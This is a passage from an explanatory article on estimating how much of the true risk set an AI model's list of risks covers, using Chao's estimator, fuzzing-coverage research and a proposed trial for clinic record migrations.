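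A model asked the same question repeatedly can quickly run out of new answers. Žatuchin (2026), in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, put 50 shopping questions to models 15 times each. Ten of the 15 answers together typically contained between 93% and 95% of the brands named across all 15. He warns that this doesn't measure how complete the full set of brands from the 15 answers was.

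### How far to trust the estimates

These estimates depend heavily on a few rare items. If the clinics' risk that appeared on two lists had appeared on only one, Chao's formula would give 10.7 instead of 8.5. If one of the risks that appeared once had appeared twice, it would give exactly 8. One mention of a risk can therefore change whether the manager thinks her lists are complete. How she merges duplicates can have the same effect, since "lost laboratory data" and "results rejected by the old inbox" could count as one risk or two.

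Small samples can also miss variety. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) calculate that ten answers will probably miss at least one meaning if there are more than four meanings, under a simple model in which some are much more common than others. According to Eriksson, the classical method works well for predicting what a second sample of about the same size will add, but predictions for a vastly larger sample need extra assumptions about how rare the rarest items are. By his rough division, the hundredfold extrapolation from theorem names needs such assumptions.

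Software testing offers a more encouraging precedent. A fuzzer tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each new program behaviour as a new species and used methods from ecology to estimate how many remained undiscovered. He ran a fuzzer on six programs for 8.2 months in total, and the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing continued. However, a planner may have only ten lists of risks to estimate from, far fewer than the millions of inputs a fuzzer produces.

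Other researchers want stronger evidence, because nobody knows the true number of reachable behaviours in a large program. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes two checks. The first is to generate artificial programs whose reachable parts are known by construction, which resembles planting flaws. The second is to regroup the results from real programs. Testers usually group results into periods of, say, 15 minutes before making an estimate. Grouping them by the hour instead shouldn't change the estimate much, so an estimate that moves a lot is probably unreliable.

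The manager could use the second check by collecting twenty lists and making the estimate twice, once from the twenty lists and once after combining them into ten pairs. If the two totals differ widely, she should ignore both. If they agree, both may still be wrong, because regrouping the lists can't reveal a risk that none of them mentions, such as the spreadsheet.

### A trial that combines the methods

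Each method misses different risks, so a good trial would use several on the same plans. It could follow fifty groups of clinics that are about to move their patient records. Because the moves haven't happened yet, no model's training data can include their outcomes.

Each planner would first write and date her own list of risks, including those she had dismissed. Four people who know different parts of the work, such as a nurse, a laboratory manager, a receptionist and a records specialist, would then write lists separately. A colleague with experience of similar moves would also write a list, which the researchers would compare directly with the model's. The model would review the same documents as that colleague ten times, without seeing anyone's list. The researchers would choose one of its ten lists at random for the main comparison and use the others to see how much its answers vary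 and how many new risks it was still adding.

The researchers would then remove any sign of who wrote each warning, and two of them would independently merge the duplicates. Staff who know the relevant part of the work would decide which warnings were real and material, using a rehearsal on copied data where possible. In a separate test, the model and the colleague would review a copy of another group's plan with flaws planted in it.

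The planners would have to receive every confirmed warning before the move, since withholding one could harm a patient. They would then prevent many of the predicted problems, so three months after the move, the researchers would interview staff and search incident records for risks that were on nobody's list.

*Four Ledgers, Not One Score* recommends keeping four kinds of records separate because each supports different conclusions. The table adapts them to plans and adds a fifth for outcomes.

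| Record | What it can show | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Recall on those flaws | How common they are in real plans |
| The model's warnings from every run | How stable its lists are | Whether the warnings are right |
| Staff verdicts on each warning | Precision | What the model missed |
| Risks that people added | Some of what the model missed | Everything it missed |
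| Problems after the move | Some of what everyone missed | Risks that never materialised |

For each run, the researchers should also record the model's name and version, its training data cutoff, the date of the run, the exact prompt and the documents supplied. For each risk, they should record who named it, whether the planner had considered it, what evidence confirmed it, how much harm it could do, and whether anyone changed the plan because of it. They should also record how long each person and model spent, because comparing a list that took a colleague two days with one that took a model two minutes is unfair unless the report gives both times.

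Suppose the lists contain 200 confirmed risks that the planners had not considered, and the model's list includes 90 of them, for an apparent coverage of 45%. The follow-up then finds 40 more that nobody had named, which lowers coverage to 90 out of 240, or 37.5%. If every confirmed risk is real, the true figure can't be higher than that, apart from chance in the choice of the fifty groups. Chao's formula, applied to the lists that people wrote, might put the total at 300, which would lower the model's coverage to 30%. The 30% figure is less certain and could be too low if the researchers failed to merge some duplicates.

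Comparing the model with the experienced colleague doesn't require an estimate of R. If the model named 90 of the confirmed risks that the planners had not considered and the colleague named 60, the model found one and a half times as many, whether the total is 240 or 2,400. The researchers should also report how many of the 90 the colleague missed and how many of the model's false alarms the planners had to check.
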